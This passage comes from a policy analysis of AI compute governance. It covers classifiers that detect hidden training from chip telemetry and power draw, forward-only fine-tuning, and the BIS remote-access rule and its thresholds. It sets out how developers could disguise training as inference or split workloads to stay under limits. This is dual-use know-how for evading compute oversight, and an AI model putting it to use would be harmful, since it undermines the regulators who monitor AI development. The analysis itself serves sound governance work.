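Supporters of linking limits can reply that they never meant to prevent jobs of this size, which BIS's 2023 example deliberately left possible. Several sets could share one forward-only run by exchanging seeds and scores, but this doesn't make them a useful pretraining cluster, because nobody has shown that forward-only pretraining can compete with backpropagation. Slow links would still obstruct the large training runs the proposals are meant to prevent.

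### Recognising training from outside the program

Another approach is to leave the hardware unrestricted and monitor how it is used. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that many proposals for regulating AI through computing power implicitly rely on being able to tell when developers are training. It cites a proposed international agreement that would monitor and restrict or ban training above certain sizes but allow inference. The paper also raises the possibility of classifying all the workloads on a chip and automatically slowing those that break the rules.

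Classifiers can use several signs, and forward-only fine-tuning affects each of them differently.

A monitor that detects training by looking for gradient traffic between chips would miss a forward-only run. Chips that train copies of a model by backpropagation exchange gigabytes of gradients at every step, but chips doing forward-only fine-tuning need to exchange only random seeds and scores. The monitor would also miss ordinary fine-tuning on a single chip, which has no such traffic.

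Training traditionally uses more precise numbers than inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes numerical precision as too unreliable to distinguish the two, because developers already train large models in 8-bit formats. Forward-only methods make it even less reliable, since some work with 4-bit weights or integer arithmetic.

**Changes to the weights.** The same report suggests monitoring values in memory, because training repeatedly updates the weights. It rates the feasibility as medium and estimates that development would take less than three years. This sign suits forward-only fine-tuning better than the other two signs do, because training by definition changes the weights. MeZO rewrites all of them four times per step. Small changes are harder to classify. Servers that offer many fine-tuned versions of a model routinely load different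 adapters during inference, so a monitor would have to distinguish loading an adapter from training one.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried to identify what a single H200 was running from its electricity use. They recorded 930 five-second traces of its current, sampled ten million times per second, while the chip ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The optimizer update made training especially recognisable.

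A forward-only run has no backward pass, but its weight updates can still be visible. MeZO rewrites the model's weights four times at each step. For the 8-billion-parameter model, each rewrite would take an H200 at least 7 milliseconds, between forward passes of about 0.2 seconds. A five-second trace would contain about a dozen steps, and a classifier could probably learn to recognise them. If the run trains only small adapters on a serving engine, the update is much smaller, and the chip does nearly the same work as when a developer scores test answers to evaluate a model. The main difference is that the training program uses the scores to change the adapter.

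A classifier with 97% accuracy would also raise many false alarms when training is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 traces come from training and that the classifier is wrong 3% of the time on every type of work. It would flag 97 training traces and 297 others, so about three out of four alarms would be false. Repeated measurements would help with a run that lasts days, provided the errors are not the same each time, but would help less with a 20-minute fine-tuning job.

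Operators who disguise training make it harder to detect. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces in which the operator tried to make training look like inference. The dataset behind *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* includes 59 disguised training workloads and 34 ordinary ones. Researchers in this field therefore don't assume that training always looks the same, and they could add forward-only runs to the examples their classifiers learn from. Whether that works will depend on how much a run differs from inference, and a run that trains adapters on a serving engine may differ too little to classify reliably.

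### Large runs and known customers

The best answer to this problem is that a monitor may not need to find every fine-tuning job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the electricity use of a whole data centre, as a meter outside the chips would record it. In the model, one dominant workload, either training or inference, runs alongside smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. The detector searches the power signal for the rhythm that training steps produce and tracks that rhythm as its frequency drifts.

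This method assumes that the training run being monitored dominates the building's power use. This assumption is reasonable for pretraining a frontier model, where thousands of chips repeat the same step for months. Fine-tuning of any kind doesn't stand out from the building's other power use. The method could therefore help verify a limit on pretraining even if forward-only fine-tuning became common, but it would reveal almost nothing about who was modifying existing models.

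Regulators can also check who is using the chips, without having to classify the work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that report their location, so that owners can show they have not passed them on to restricted buyers. It also discusses offline licensing, in which a chip needs a valid licence to keep working. Customer checks at cloud providers serve a similar purpose. These measures work equally well against backpropagation and forward-only fine-tuning because they depend on who the user is.

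Location checks are much less useful once the government has approved the buyer. A Chinese company that lawfully bought an H20 for inference could fine-tune an open-weight model on it and still pass a location check. To stop that, the government would have to refuse the sale or make the licence depend on a promise about use that it cannot reliably verify.

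## Limits on the total amount of computing power

A government that cannot check how a buyer uses its chips can instead limit the total computing power the buyer gets. Nobody then has to decide whether forward-only fine-tuning is training or inference, because forward and backward passes count toward the same limit. BIS adopted such a limit in November 2026 for Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries.

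### The remote-access rule

An analysis in the National Law Review (2026) links the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the largest importers of advanced AI chips to the fact that Chinese companies could apparently rent chips abroad that they could not buy. On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim final rule to close this gap, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

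A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to covered companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP scores of the chips involved. Covered companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no licence exceptions apply.

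The limit also applies after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for permitted customers and later gives covered companies more computing power than the threshold allows, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), this rule applies to whoever has the equipment, even if they took no part in importing it.

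Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting capacity between buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres. It defines these as sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. But the threshold applies to each data centre rather than each customer, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in all, without any of the ten reaching it. If the company used the sites together in one pretraining run, they would probably count as linked. It is less clear whether they would if they only exchanged the seeds and scores of a forward-only run. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also find it unclear whether an operator has to add together the capacity it rents to separate covered companies.

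A second test applies to smaller data centres. BIS now reads a 2023 control as requiring a licence when a covered company is a data centre's main remote user, with more than half of its computing power. A site that rents 60 of its 100 H100s to one Chinese company would need a licence, even though it is far below the 12,000,000 threshold. Each of the ten operators in the example would therefore need at least 1,400 H100s to rent out 700 without a licence.

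The limit does not apply to data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company can rent many H100s from an American site without triggering this rule.

BIS made one exception based on use. Exporters need no licence if covered companies use the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, and the exporter reports the arrangement. WilmerHale note that the definition excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. The exception brings back some of the difficulty of sorting chips by purpose, since somebody has to establish that the chips are used for nothing else. But it does not separate training from inference, so an online retailer may do both as long as the model only ranks, filters or suggests.

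The rule is an interim final rule, so it has been binding since its publication on 19 November 2026, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already provided a "significant" volume of computing power to covered companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose, but WilmerHale thinks BIS meant the 12,000,000 threshold.

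### Which chips count

The covered items are the chips in 3A090 (excluding separate high-bandwidth memory), computers that contain those chips, and some related products. The H20 falls just outside 3A090, so a data centre's H20s should not count towards the total. This is an inference from the list of covered items, which does not name the H20.

If H20s counted towards the threshold, about 5,070 would reach it. Because they don't, a foreign data centre could rent 50,000 of them, with a combined TPP of 118 million, to a Chinese company without adding anything to its total. Those 50,000 chips are more than the 30,000 to 46,000 H20s that would match the estimated Blackwell hardware behind Kimi K3. Nvidia made the H20 for China, so few foreign data centres are likely to have many. This gap in the rule matters more for chips that are still on sale below the 3A090 limits, such as the graphics cards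 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered by the million in 2026.

TPP does not include memory, so a data centre can also replace 758 H100s with 758 H200s and generate up to 43% more text under the same limit when it runs small batches.

### From the threshold to training runs

TPP multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation, so the threshold converts directly into speed:

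12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second at peak

The National Law Review puts the threshold at 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 B200s. The H100s would need about one megawatt, a tenth of the power at which BIS's May 2025 guidance called for extra scrutiny. The threshold is also less than half the 26,900,000 TPP that the AI diffusion framework would have let each customer import per year without a licence.

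At 40% utilisation, the chips deliver 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens by backpropagation takes:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

4.2 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) = 140 seconds

With 50 times the arithmetic, slightly more than MeZO used in the OPT-13B experiments, the job requires 2.1 × 10²¹ operations and takes 7,000 seconds, a little under two hours. At the same speed, a pretraining run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a common outside estimate for GPT-4, takes 6.7 × 10⁷ seconds, or 2.1 years.

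| Job on 12,000,000 aggregate TPP at 40% utilisation | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 70 billion parameters by backpropagation | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 140 seconds |
| The same job at 50 times the arithmetic | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 1.9 hours |
| Pretraining | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |

Only a very large error in the utilisation figure would change the conclusion. At 4% utilisation, ordinary fine-tuning takes 23 minutes, the forward-only run 19 hours and pretraining 21 years. Developers who do the arithmetic in 8 bits could at best halve the times in the table. The conversion slightly overstates the 16-bit capacity of some newer chips. TPP uses a chip's best-scoring number format, so a chip that is unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic reaches the threshold with less 16-bit capacity.

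Such a limit therefore constrains frontier pretraining, at least on the chips it counts, but barely affects fine-tuning. Over a year, a customer just below the threshold could run the 70-billion-parameter job about 225,000 times with backpropagation, or 4,500 times with a forward-only method that needs 50 times as much arithmetic. Forward-only methods have no advantage over backpropagation under this limit because they use up the allowance faster, but each run still uses too little of it for the difference to matter.

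The threshold limits speed, so a customer can still perform more operations by running the chips for longer. One year at 40% utilisation yields 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly half of the pretraining run in the table. The abandoned control on model weights counted operations over a model's whole history, so spreading them over a longer period would not have avoided it. A developer who needs two years for one run will usually have fallen far behind by the end.

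Inference also counts toward the limit. Processing a prompt takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, so the same chips could process about 2.1 million tokens per second with the 70-billion-parameter model, or roughly 1,070 prompts of 2,000 tokens. That is plenty for a company's internal use but probably too little for a popular chatbot. Deploying a model at scale can therefore exceed the limit even when modifying it does not.

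### Large-scale reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning falls between fine-tuning and pretraining in how much computing power it uses. The amount varies greatly because developers can choose how many answers the model generates, how long those answers are and how many rounds of updates to run.

The commonly reported figure for DeepSeek's R1, whose training after pretraining consisted mostly of reinforcement learning, is about 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so 758 chips would need:

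147,000 ÷ 758 = 194 hours, or about 8 days

The week-long production run that Gao and colleagues described was larger. Its 3,000 or more GPUs used at least 504,000 GPU-hours, which would take 758 GPUs of the same average speed about four weeks. A limit of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP thus slows projects of this size without preventing them. It would slow a developer much more if they used as many operations for reinforcement learning as for a large pretraining run. Performing 2 × 10²⁵ operations would take over two years, and probably longer, because generating answers leaves many of a chip's arithmetic units idle.

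Chips that don't count toward the limit weaken it further. At the ratio in that production run, only about 500 of 3,000 GPUs update the weights. A Chinese developer could rent 500 H100s abroad to do this, which is below the threshold, and generate the answers on H20s in China. Zhong and colleagues' StreamRL already allows this kind of split. Linking the sites wouldn't raise the total, because the H20s still don't count toward it. The developer would have to send new weights across a border after each step, which is possible but awkward.

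With evolution strategies, a developer who had enough H20s would not need to rent anything.

### How much the January 2026 rule could admit

The January 2026 rule also contains a quantity limit, the cap on shipments of each chip at half of its US sales. CNAS estimated that it could admit chips with the computing power of about 890,000 H200s. The estimate combines several assumptions:

- Nvidia had sold two million H200s by the end of 2025. CNAS inferred this from Epoch AI's estimate of 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation and the date when H200 deliveries began.
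- AMD had sold MI325Xs equal to 97,000 H200s, measured by 8-bit arithmetic.
- About 85% of these chips went to US customers. CNAS took this share from data on AI supercomputers in early 2025, leaving out China.
- US purchases of both chips had nearly stopped growing, so the cap would stay roughly where it was.
- The government would approve only the H200 and the MI325X, the two chips on which it could collect its 25% fee.

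The calculation is (2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 ÷ 2 ≈ 891,000. The 85% US share is the easiest figure to doubt because it describes computing power in general, not these two chips. At 60%, the total would fall to about 629,000. The last assumption matters more, since CNAS estimated that the total would be 2.3 million H200-equivalents if the government approved every chip the rule newly made eligible, including the H100.

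Even the lower totals far exceed the remote-access threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. Together, 890,000 H200s have a TPP of about 14 billion, nearly 1,200 times the threshold, though the cap applies to a whole country's imports and the threshold to access through one data centre or linked group. A tenth of those chips, at 40% utilisation, would finish the pretraining run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations in less than a week. If China took its full allowance, the cap would therefore do little to restrain pretraining there. In 2026, Beijing's own import restrictions did more to restrain it than the cap did.

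A fixed cap on total computing power becomes tighter over time relative to American computing power. CNAS notes that the latter has been growing about threefold a year, so the US lead would widen if exports to China stayed the same. It also warns that the government can raise the cap or approve exports above it whenever it chooses.

### The case against quantity limits

Foreign data centres bear much of the burden of a rule aimed at Chinese companies. An operator in an allied country may have to obtain a licence to keep serving existing customers, and applying by the February deadline is not enough. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) counters that the rule does not ban US chips and requires a licence only above the threshold, which is a good answer for an operator with few Chinese customers.

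It works less well in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the same rule requires a licence for advanced chips regardless of how the buyer intends to use them. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, so a Malaysian operator may need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same country can import without one. BIS justifies the requirement by citing the risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. The surge in imports to Southeast Asia could reflect diversion, but it could also reflect a rental business that many companies believed was legal.

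Checking customers is the other large expense. A chip supplier has to collect information about how a data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.

A limit on quantity should be easier to check than a limit on use. Cloud providers already measure how much capacity each customer rents, for billing, and don't have to work out whether the chips are training a model or running one. This is less of an advantage because BIS also covers indirect access. If a European company rents 1,000 H100s and trains a model on them for a Chinese client, or provides the client with models, the capacity can count towards the threshold. The cloud provider then has to know something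 about its customers' work, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that many existing contracts don't entitle it to that information.

Screening also depends on the honesty of whoever does it. CNAS called it unrealistic to expect a Chinese cloud company such as Alibaba to report its customers against the Communist Party's wishes. Operators in third countries have more reason to cooperate because they need licences and future deliveries of American chips, but they can only report what their customers reveal.

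CNAS estimates that Chinese companies' own chip production in 2026 will be over 500 times the remote-access threshold, and a limit on rented American chips does not reduce it. A quantity limit can still matter if domestic supply remains short. The rule also addresses part of that supply by making it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign foundries. CNAS considers high-bandwidth memory the main bottleneck and warns that production could be much higher if China overcomes it. China already has enough chips for small fine-tuning jobs, so none of this affects them.

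BIS's legal authority is the least settled point. BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that the export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

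BIS answers that it is regulating the chips, not the rental service, and that a change in their use abroad counts as a transfer. That reasoning looks strongest when a supplier sells and ships chips to a data centre whose plans it knows, and weaker when an operator signs up a new customer for chips it already owns, without moving them.

BIS also claimed that its 2023 rule had always restricted exports made on behalf of a Chinese company that would be a data centre's main remote user. It advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's assertions about past deployments as "contestable". The assertions also fit poorly with BIS's request for a new law, although even on BIS's reading, the 2023 rule would not have covered minority users.

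If a court rejected BIS's power over chips already installed, the licence requirement for new shipments could remain in force. Data centres replace their hardware every few years, so the limit would take effect gradually, while Chinese customers kept the capacity they already rent.
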